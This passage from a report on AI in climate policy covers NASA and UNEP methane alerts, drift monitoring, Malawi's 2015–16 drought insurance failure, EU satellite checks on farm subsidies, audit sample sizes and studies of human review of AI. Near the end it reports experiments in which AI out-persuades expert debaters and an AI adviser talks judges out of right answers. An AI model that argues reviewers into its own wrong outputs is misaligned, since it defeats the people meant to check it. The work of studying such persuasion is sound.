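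Since January 2026, NASA has run the same system on every new EMIT scene. By the end of March, it had processed 7,976 scenes and sent 46 alerts, about one every two days. Of these, 43 were correct, one was wrong and two were unclear. This error rate is well below the earlier one in eight, but with so few alerts the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

The system achieves this accuracy by leaving out most plumes. It found about 5 plumes per thousand scenes, while MARS analysts confirmed about 125 flags per thousand EMIT scenes. The comparison is rough, because NASA's system processes every scene, including many far from any industry, but the difference is large. The method also doesn't yet work as well for ammonia, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide, whose patterns are harder to recognise.

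NASA's analysts still check each alert. They estimate that confirming and outlining a high-confidence plume against a complex background takes about 26 minutes, and rejecting a false one takes about 10. At 10 minutes per flag, the MARS backlog would take one person about ten years. Most of those flags are probably much easier to dismiss, but the backlog would still take 940 hours at 30 seconds per flag. NASA expects a future satellite mission to cover more than 35 times as much ground as EMIT, so reviewing everything by hand will become even less realistic.

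MARS could become human-on-the-loop for large, clear plumes, sending those notices immediately while analysts still approve the doubtful ones. NASA's reviewers sometimes first saw a scene more than a month after the satellite recorded it, and a large leak can do a lot of damage in that time. But a false notice would lead a company to carry out an unnecessary inspection and would somewhat damage UNEP's credibility. Whether faster notices are worth these drawbacks depends on how many would be false and how quickly anyone would act on the true ones.

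### Thirteen replies per hundred alerts

Most MARS notifications get no response, a problem that adding a fourth analyst to the review would not solve. At the COP29 summit in November 2024, UNEP disclosed that only 1 per cent had received one. A year later, *An Eye on Methane 2025* (UNEP, 2025) put the figure at just over 12 per cent and attributed the increase partly to closer contact with governments. In June 2026, UNEP (2026) announced that the rate had reached 13 per cent and set a target of 80 per cent by 2030.

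UNEP counts a response when somebody investigates the alert and sends back information, so a reply that explains the leak would count even if nobody has fixed it. UNEP doesn't count a repair that the company never reports.

The average also hides large differences between countries. In June 2026, ten countries had response rates of at least 80 per cent. If those rates and the global rate of 13 per cent cover the same alerts, the ten countries can have received at most about 16 per cent of them, because answering 80 per cent of a larger share would have raised the global rate above 13 per cent. The countries that receive most of the alerts therefore answer very few. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that by November the number of countries above 80 per cent had risen to 13, nine of which answered every alert, and that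 MARS had confirmed action on 46 sources. UNEP's announcement gave no new global rate. For governments that have no procedure for handling alerts, the International Energy Agency and UNEP's observatory offer one that they can adapt to their own laws and budgets, in IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*.

When UNEP gets a reply to an alert, it often relies on the company's own account of what happened. In the Argentine province of Neuquén, officials inspected a site after a MARS alert and found that it had released gas without burning it, which showed that the operator's first reports were wrong. Without the inspection, the operator's version might have gone into the record. The operator promised maintenance after the inspection, and satellites have since detected a working flare and no further plumes.

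The Zaggut case is less clear. UNEP lists it among the actions that companies took in response to its notices, and Růžička and colleagues describe it as a repair that machine learning made possible. But the company reported that the leak lasted about four hours before the operator relit the flare, and EMIT data take at least twelve hours to reach NASA's archive, according to the NASA study by Růžička and colleagues. If the image came from EMIT, the operator had stopped the leak before any analyst could have seen it, so MARS documented the repair but did not cause it.

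UNEP also uses later satellite images to check whether a repair has worked. A single image in which the AI finds no plume is weak evidence, because the AI missed a third of plumes in the test. Three such images in a row would cut the risk of missing a continuing leak to 1 in 27 if the AI's misses were independent, but at a single site they probably aren't, since terrain that hid a plume in the first image is still there in the third. An analyst who searches the images without relying on the AI's outlines reduces the risk further. However, satellites detect only leaks of more than about 100 kilograms an hour, so a partial repair that brings a leak below that level looks the same as a complete one.

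## What has to be monitored once a system is in use?

A methane analyst who rejects a false plume corrects one output, but she may not notice if the share of false flags rises slowly over two years, because she sees them one at a time. Somebody has to add up the results, compare them with those of the original tests, and have the authority to correct or stop the system. An office needs this monitoring whether or not the law requires it. Monitoring is also needed when the software stays the same, because a model can become less accurate as real-world conditions change.

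### Five changes to watch for

| What changes | Measurable sign | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Share of inputs beyond the range of the training data | The forecaster on duty and the official who acts on the forecast |
| Sensors | Share of flags that analysts confirm, counted separately for each instrument | The developers and the head of the analysts |
| Land use | Share of sampled sites where the crop or land cover differs from what the modellers assumed | The ministry that supplied the assumption |
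| Supplier's model version | Number of answers that change when staff rerun a fixed set of test cases | The official who can refuse the update |
| People's behaviour | Number of cases just below a detection limit | The officials who enforce the policy |

Record temperatures at weather stations are a simple measure of a changing climate. If the climate were stable, each station would have a 1 in 31 chance that its hottest day this year would be hotter than any in the previous 30 years. A country with 200 stations would then have six or seven such records a year on average. Neighbouring stations tend to break records together, so a single year with 30 records is weak evidence of change. Several such years in a row mean that a model trained on the older data is often working in conditions outside the range of that data.

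Averages can hide the other changes. A single confirmation rate for all methane flags, for example, would have hidden how much worse the AI did on images from an instrument it hadn't been trained on. If a new version of a language model gets five test answers wrong that the old version got right, and five right that it got wrong, the score stays the same although ten answers have changed. A fall in how often reviewers override the system could mean that the outputs have improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking them.

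Changes in behaviour are hard to monitor because the policy causes them. Suppose a bank's deforestation system ignores clearings of less than one hectare. Farmers who find this out can clear 0.9 hectares at a time, so alerts fall and the policy seems to be working. A sudden rise in clearings just under one hectare would reveal the change, but only if someone measures clearings that the system ignores.

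An office can check for unusual inputs from the first day, because the check doesn't require knowing which outputs were right. But the inputs can look normal while their relationship to the outcome changes. To detect that kind of distribution shift, someone has to compare the outputs with what happened. Malawi is the best-documented example in climate policy.

### Malawi's drought insurance, 2015–16

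Malawi's government bought drought insurance for the October 2015 to April 2016 season from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company. It paid a $4.7 million premium for up to $30 million of cover. The scheme used Africa RiskView, a conventional model rather than AI. The model uses satellite rainfall estimates to calculate whether a reference crop got enough water, then estimates how many people a shortfall affects and converts that number into a cost. A payout was due only if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for ActionAid, a campaign group that opposes this kind of insurance.

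Malawi's rains came late and were interrupted by long dry spells. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which UK aid paid for, gives the ARC model's mid-season estimate as 4 million people affected in one passage and 2 million in another. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate dropped to about 20,000 (Reeves gives 20,594), but the crops had already failed. The president declared an emergency in April 2016. Malawian officials who worked on the model refused to sign its end-of-season report. In May, an assessment by the government, UN agencies and NGOs found that 6.5 million people would need food aid.

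African Risk Capacity and Malawian experts then checked fields in three districts. A consultant studied five districts in May and surveyed the whole country in August and September. In November, African Risk Capacity (2016) announced the cause. The model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to maize that takes about 90. A three-week dry spell hit the faster maize while it was flowering, and it had no time to recover when the rain returned, whereas the slower maize in the model recovered.

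With the faster maize, the model showed about 2 million people affected, and the insurer agreed to pay about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the declaration of emergency and eight months later than Malawi's plan had assumed. It covered about 2 per cent of the $395 million the government needed for its response.

The government had helped to cause the change in crops. e-Pact reports that it expected an El Niño year, so it advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize and gave free seed to about 1.8 million people. Another part of the government was meanwhile insuring the old crop. African Risk Capacity told Reeves that data on the change weren't available when the experts set up the model. Even so, the modellers could easily have learned of the change from the seed programme's records if someone had had the job of passing them on. Checking the rainfall data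 would probably not have helped, since African Risk Capacity found that the satellite figures agreed with those from Malawi's ground stations. Some Malawian technicians disputed this, telling e-Pact they had found a correlation of only 60 per cent.

The maize may not explain the whole failure. The consultant found low yields for slow-maturing varieties too, and many farmers blamed the heat, which the model left out. Reeves also reports that the insurer had tried the faster-maturing maize in an earlier analysis and still not reached the trigger. e-Pact concluded that the wrong crop was probably a significant cause but could not confirm that it was the only one. Even the corrected figure of 2 million is far below 6.5 million, although that number includes people who were hungry for other reasons, such as earlier floods. Reviewers may be tempted to stop looking for other errors once one correction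 produces the expected answer.

VOA reported that the insurer, African Risk Capacity, rejected ActionAid's findings. The insurer pointed to its 2014 payouts of $26.3 million to Senegal, Niger and Mauritania, where it said the model's estimates had closely matched the season's outcomes. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the model works in a different country after farmers there changed crops. Malawi didn't renew its policy for the following season. It later returned to the scheme and received $11.2 million for the 2024 drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

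In a conventional model, the maize's growing time is a number that an expert can find and change. A neural network trained on past rainfall and harvests would have learned the same outdated assumption in a form no one could read. The only sign of the error would have been a mismatch between its predictions and the harvest, so comparing outputs with outcomes matters even more for AI.

### How the EU checks its farm monitoring

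The EU looks for such mismatches every year when it monitors farm subsidies, which the European Commission puts at about €50 billion a year. Many payments depend on what farmers do with each field, and some reward environmental practices. Member states must track this with the EU's Sentinel satellites, using what the rules call an area monitoring system. Conference slides from the European Environment Agency show how it works for wheat. Software follows the greenness of a field through the year and checks that the crop grows, ripens and disappears at harvest, leaving bare soil. In one set of 1,900 parcels of maize and grassland, 20 were marked yellow, meaning the evidence was inconclusive. An early European Commission proposal relied on machine learning to recognise crops, and the rules now give priority to automated analysis.

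Ireland uses the system on about 1.3 million parcels, including those in its Agri-Climate Rural Environment Scheme, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *AMS checking compliance with ACRES actions*. Irish Farmers Journal's *Seven ACRES actions to be monitored by AMS in 2025* reports that farmers respond to a notification with a photograph taken in an app, and that an inspector may follow up. If farmers don't respond, their payment may be late. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) requires countries to tell farmers about ineligible land or land use as soon as the system detects it, so that farmers can correct their claims.

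As with Brazil's credit rule, farmers' complaints reveal false alarms but not misses. An annual quality assessment can catch both. The EU had already begun annual checks of its register of farm parcels in 2010. According to a European Commission history, the recorded area of nearly a quarter of the parcels in that register could be more than 10 per cent wrong.

The rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026) for assessing the monitoring system have applied since 1 January 2026. Each country checks a representative sample of parcels, which must cover every area-based payment with at least one condition that the system can monitor. Staff compare the system's decisions with images from the same year that show reliably what was on the ground, or visit the field if necessary. Countries report errors, meaning incorrect decisions about whether a parcel met a condition, in hectares.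 They also count the parcels where the system found a breach and those that still didn't meet the conditions after the deadline for corrections.

If the results are bad, the country has to propose remedies in its report to the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026) allows the Commission to demand an action plan if the country makes too little progress on them, and requires it to do so if the same serious deficiencies appear in a second consecutive year without any improvement. This process is slow. Reports are due in February, so a serious fault in the summer of 2026 would appear in the February 2027 report, and a plan would become mandatory only if the fault was still there in February 2028.

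The assessment measures errors by hectare, so one wrong decision on a 40-hectare field counts as much as wrong decisions on 40 one-hectare fields. A system could therefore treat many small farms badly and still have a low error. The assessment also leaves out conditions that satellites and photographs can't show, partly to spare farmers visits. In *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023), EuroGeographics, the association of Europe's mapping agencies, warned of a lack of reference data, especially for rare crops and forbidden practices. Even a correct decision doesn't show that a payment helped the environment. If a scheme pays farmers to mow late so that birds can nest, the assessment can confirm the mowing date, but checking whether the birds benefited requires a separate count.

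### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor who samples too few cases will mostly see chance variation. Suppose that a system made errors in 5 per cent of cases when the office approved it, and the office wants to know if the rate has risen to 10 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of cases it needs is approximately

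n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. For these error rates,

n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 150

Among 150 cases, the office should expect seven or eight errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 13 errors, it has a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 75 per cent chance of detecting the rise. At 12 errors, the chances are 7 and 83 per cent. Because errors come in whole numbers, no threshold for 150 cases gives chances of exactly 5 and 80 per cent.

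A system with thousands of outputs can supply 150 cases within weeks. The alerts that led Brazil's development bank to refuse loans, for example, averaged about 143 a month. At half an hour per case, one person could audit 150 cases in two weeks. The office has to draw the cases at random. To find misses, it also has to include cases the system didn't flag.

A system that informs twelve decisions a year would take twelve and a half years to supply 150 cases. By then the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times, so the cases would come from several different models. Detecting even a jump from 5 to 20 per cent with the same reliability takes 27 cases, or more than two years of decisions, assuming somebody can tell soon afterwards whether each decision was right.

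Frequent testing can also produce false alarms. If an office runs a separate test every month, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system hasn't changed. A first alarm should therefore usually lead to a second, larger audit rather than an immediate stop. The exception is an error that would do more harm in a few more weeks than an unnecessary stop would.

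### Decisions too rare to audit

For decisions like a carbon price, no error rate is available, so an office has to rely on weaker evidence. It can start with early indicators. A model that projects emissions in 2050 also implies how much coal power stations will burn next year and how many heat pumps people will buy. If these short-term projections turn out to be wrong, the one for 2050 deserves less trust. If they are right, they support it only to a limited extent, because next year is easier to predict than 2050.

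The office should record the predictions before the decision takes effect, with a range for each, or people will remember them as more accurate than they were. Suppose each of the twelve decisions comes with five predictions for the following year, and the system gives each result an 80 per cent chance of falling within its range. Of the 60 results a year, about 12 should then fall outside their ranges. If 25 do, the ranges are too narrow. At this rate the office collects 150 checks in two and a half years instead of twelve and a half. These checks provide less evidence than 150 independent cases would, because a recession could upset most of a year's predictions at once.

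A reassessment needs a fixed date, because without one probably nobody will reopen a settled decision. Malawi's insurance ran for one season at a time, so each renewal was a good time to check whether farmers were still growing the same maize. The date should be early enough for the office to act on the findings.

Officials can also choose steps they can later change. Suppose a sea wall high enough for any likely rise costs $150 million. A lower wall on stronger foundations costs $110 million, and raising it later costs another $60 million. If p is the probability that it will need raising, the lower wall's expected cost is 110 + 60p million dollars. This is less than $150 million as long as p is below two-thirds. A minister who doubts the sea level projection therefore only needs to know whether p is clearly below two-thirds. But the lower wall is a good choice only if somebody keeps measuring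 the sea and a later government will pay to raise the wall in time.

### When to stop, and what to do instead

Monitoring achieves little if nobody has decided beforehand what to do about a bad result. A stopping rule needs a threshold, a named person with the authority to act on it, and a fallback. For methane alerts, the rule might be that if an audit finds more than 12 wrong notices in 150, the head of the analysts suspends the AI's flags and the team goes back to searching the images itself.

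The threshold for stopping the AI should depend on how good the fallback is. If the AI's error rate has doubled to 10 per cent but people working without it get 12 per cent wrong, stopping it will lead to more errors. If people get only 6 per cent wrong but can handle only a tenth of the cases, the office has to weigh the errors it would avoid against the cases nobody would look at.

The person with authority to stop the system shouldn't need permission from those whose budgets or reputations depend on it. In Malawi, the officials who saw the error could refuse to sign a report but couldn't start a review. African Risk Capacity confirmed to Reeves that it had no procedure for reviewing payout decisions. A senior Malawian official said that the organization's secretariat had turned down a request for one, and that the government had to take its case to the board.

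One argument against such a procedure was that this kind of insurance is meant to pay quickly because nobody has to agree on the damage, and it would lose that advantage if every result were open to negotiation. The German government, one of the scheme's main backers, publicly opposed any precedent for renegotiating payouts. A narrower rule might have met this objection. The insurer would pay at once whenever the model triggered a payout, and would hold a review with a fixed deadline only when the model showed no disaster but the national food assessment did. Premiums would have to rise to cover the extra payouts. Under this rule, a review would have started in May 2016, when the assessment found 6.5 million people in need and the model showed about 20,000.

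A fallback works only if staff can still run it. Weather forecasters could switch back to the European Centre's physics-based model the same day, because it still runs alongside the AI one. An agency that has let its field inspectors go can't get them back in a week, even if its contingency plan depends on them. Once a month, methane analysts could search a random set of scenes without the AI's outlines to keep in practice. Comparing their finds with the AI's flags would also reveal some plumes the AI missed, which an audit of the flags alone can't do.

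## Do human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

A rule for when to stop using an AI system compares the system's error rate with that of people working alone. If the office keeps the system and has people review its outputs, it also needs to know the error rate of the AI and the reviewers together. Few studies measure this in climate policy. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people sort images, judge texts or choose between job applicants.

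### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output, such as a false methane plume, or to overlook a real plume because the software didn't flag it.

People can also reject automated advice that is more reliable than their own judgment, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

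Whether reviewers rely too much on an AI seems to depend on who they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake or expertise in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where specialists did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for satellite analysts, but less so for ministry officials who must review the output of an economic model they have never worked with.

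Reliable software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose that a system produces N yes/no outputs and a share e of them are wrong. Reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly overturn a share f of the correct ones. Without review there are eN errors. With review there are

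errors = (1 − c)eN + f(1 − e)N

The first term counts the AI's errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors that reviewers add. If both kinds do equal harm, review helps only if

c·e > f(1 − e)

Human review can increase the total number of errors even when reviewers catch most of the AI's mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, 20 errors remain. If they also overturn 5 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, they add about 48 new errors, for a total of about 68, compared with 50 before the review. This happens because there are 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken overturning adds more errors than the reviewers remove.

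The same reviewers would be very useful with a less accurate system:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 54 |
| 5% | 50 | 68 |
| 10% | 100 | 85 |
| 30% | 300 | 155 |
| 90% | 900 | 365 |

The reviewers do as much good as harm when the system is wrong 7.7 per cent of the time. About ten in eleven of the methane flags that UNEP's analysts reviewed were false. Even careless review is worthwhile at that error rate, which is close to the one in the table's bottom row.

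We can also write the condition as c/f > (1 − e)/e, which means that reviewers have to be better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones as the system improves. They must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one when 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and more than 99 times as likely when 1 per cent are wrong.

An office can't tell from the number of overrides whether its reviewers are good enough. In the example, they overturn about 78 outputs in 1,000, and most of those outputs were correct. Reviewers who caught all 50 errors and overturned only 3 per cent of the correct outputs would also produce about 78 overrides, but 28 outputs would be wrong after review instead of 68.

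Unequal costs can reverse the answer. Suppose that the 1,000 outputs are flags for illegal clearing, and that a bank refuses a loan whenever a flag stands. Without review, 50 farmers who cleared land lawfully lose their loans. With review, only 20 do, but 47 or 48 farmers who cleared land illegally get loans. If w is the harm of refusing a lawful farmer, measured against the harm of financing an illegal clearing, review helps when

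w·c·e > f(1 − e)

With these figures, human review is the better choice only if w is more than about 1.6. An official who thinks wrongly refusing a farmer is twice as bad as financing illegal clearing should therefore have people review the flags. If the official thinks the two are equally bad, it would be better to let the flags stand and rely on farmers to contest the wrong ones.

The formula assumes that overturning a wrong output produces a right one, which is true when the answer is yes or no. But a minister who correctly rejects the AI's recommended carbon price may replace it with one that is just as wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, c should count only the errors that reviewers correct, which will usually be a smaller share than the errors they notice.

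### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer does.

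On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences are a loss of 2.3 points and a gain of 6.4 points. An agency that only compares its staff's results with and without the AI will usually find that the staff do better with it, but won't learn whether they make the AI's results better or worse.

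The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

One study gave online workers two tasks, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both. In the first, which was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people who saw the AI's answer 69 per cent. In the second, which was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent.

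The formula limits how often participants could have corrected the AI's mistakes and overturned its right answers. With the birds, errors fell from 27 to 10 per cent, so participants must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes (17/27). With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31 per cent. If participants corrected half of the AI's mistakes there, they must also have overturned about 24 per cent of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

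The same study included satellite image classification, the closest task in this literature to checking a deforestation alert. In most of the other experiments, participants chose from a fixed set of answers, as they would when checking an alert. Choosing a carbon price is very different. Drafting a policy brief is closer to what Vaccaro and colleagues call creation tasks, where humans and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations. But only 34 results concerned such tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero.

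Those experiments mostly used older, specialised AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people did better with the AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with the AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. This gap is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap and the experiments cover different tasks, so it doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

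In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they described as a sanity check. Even if they had found no mistakes in 30 papers, the true error rate at that stage could have been almost 10 per cent. A second AI from another developer largely agreed with the first, but the paper acknowledges that the two may make similar errors.

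Neither analysis shows that an office should remove its reviewers whenever the AI does better on average. The comparison with "the better of the two" requires known answers, and nobody knows the right carbon price. A government may also want a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy, for example so that a farmer can ask someone why a bank refused a loan.

### What officials do with advice

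Public officials seem to defer to software less than is commonly feared. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants who were told the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

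A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they found no selective adherence either. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate parents who received childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more wary.

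In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. This selectivity protects against some bad advice, but an officer who accepts only the recommendations she already agrees with will make the same decisions, and the same mistakes, as she would have made without the system.

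The largest experiment on professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" they assessed were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each applicant had done. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

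One group of professionals decided without AI advice. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, and the researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

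The professionals did not follow the AI's advice very often, and they followed the generic AI about as often as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they earned no more than the group without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

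The AI still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. So the AI's bias influenced even people who rejected much of its advice and had read a warning about it. A low rate of agreement with the AI therefore does not prove that reviewers are filtering out its faults. EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

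In all three studies, people judged other people, which is a different task from those in climate policy. The closest parallel is probably an AI system that rates countries' climate plans or ranks districts for flood protection money. An official who already considers a government unreliable might accept a low rating for its plan without scrutiny but question a high one. Satellite analysts have fewer stereotypes to draw on, although NASA's reviewers were more willing to believe a plume was real when it was beside an industrial site than when it was in the wilderness.

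### When the AI knows more than the reviewer

Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time on a yes/no question and its reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If she overrides it whenever she disagrees, she catches 80 per cent of its errors but also overturns 20 per cent of its correct outputs. The final answer is always her own, so the error rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent. To improve on the AI, she has to override it only when she has good reason to think it is wrong.

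She may have such a reason even if the AI is better on average, because she may have information it lacks. The Malawian officials who refused to sign the drought model's report knew that the harvest had failed. Methane analysts can see a site's history, which developers kept out of the AI. Reviewers of a strong system probably do best when they concentrate on information the system lacks. *AutoAnalysis* offers some support for this, because combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

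A language model can also argue with the reviewer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current models are in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

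The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved them about 13 points more. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different human groups. In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

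The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it. An office could therefore limit how much an assistant may write in support of a recommendation. This would be a modest protection, because the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

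These experiments measured changes in opinion, not whether people caught errors, and most of the proposals had no right answer. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade. An assistant that recommends a flood defence has no such instruction, although an official who asks it to defend its recommendation comes close to giving one. The debate experiment by Rahman and colleagues provides more direct evidence. About half of the judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after a single AI adviser argued for the wrong one.

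Checking each claim doesn't fully protect a reviewer from persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's minds, and 95.7 per cent of its claims passed the study's accuracy test. People were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Disclosing that intent helps when an official uses a lobbyist's chatbot, but her own ministry's assistant has no declared intent to persuade.

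### Explanations, confidence scores and training

Explanations of AI output, which institutions often promise as a remedy for poor review, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together in the 2024 meta-analysis. They also had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it provided explanations. However, that result is exploratory, and it compares people using AI with people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help reviewers improve on the AI's own results.

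Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests why the findings differ. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A page number, for example, lets an official check a methane figure in a minute. Three fluent paragraphs on why a carbon price is optimal give her more to read without making the price any easier to check. They may also make the recommended price more convincing, since *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations add to the credibility of a language model's advice.

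Showing reviewers the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis either. Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which outputs people review. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, suppose the AI marks 100 outputs as doubtful, and these include 30 of the errors. Reviewers who see only those 100 would catch 18 errors and overturn three or four correct outputs. This would reduce the number of errors from 50 to about 36, whereas having the same people review everything would raise it to 68. The approach works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. That may not be true under distribution shift, so the office would also need to check a random sample of the confident outputs.

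*Trusting the Tool* also reports that reviewers rely less on the AI when they form their own opinion first, the measure that Sterz and colleagues mention. But reducing automation bias in this way can increase total errors when the AI is already very accurate. Suppose the measure raises the share of AI errors that reviewers catch from 60 to 80 per cent, and the share of correct outputs they overturn from 5 to 8 per cent. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the total of missed errors and wrongly overturned outputs rises from 68 to 86 per 1,000. If it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the total falls from 155 to 116.

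The best recent evidence on training comes from an experiment by Kahn and colleagues with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education, the cadets were better at judging when to rely on the algorithm. The task is somewhat like confirming a plume, where an analyst also has to decide what an ambiguous signal shows.

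All the cadets had taken courses on AI and on high-stakes decisions. But people who get into West Point differ from the public in other ways, fewer than half of those invited took part in the study, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training was the cause. To find out, researchers would have to assign officials to training at random and count the errors they catch afterwards.

Such training would need to cover the particular system, not just AI in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. Participants in Faas and colleagues' exam-marking workshops preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and check there, rather than check every answer. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and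 complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

An office can provide that feedback by mixing outputs with known answers into the normal work and recording what reviewers do with them. With about 90 wrong outputs, it can estimate to within 10 percentage points the share that reviewers catch. The share of correct outputs they overturn is much smaller, so it needs a more precise estimate. If that share is around 5 per cent, measuring it to within 2 points takes about 450 correct outputs. A ministry that receives only a dozen recommendations a year would have to test its reviewers on past or invented cases.

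## How does oversight become a formality, and what prevents it?

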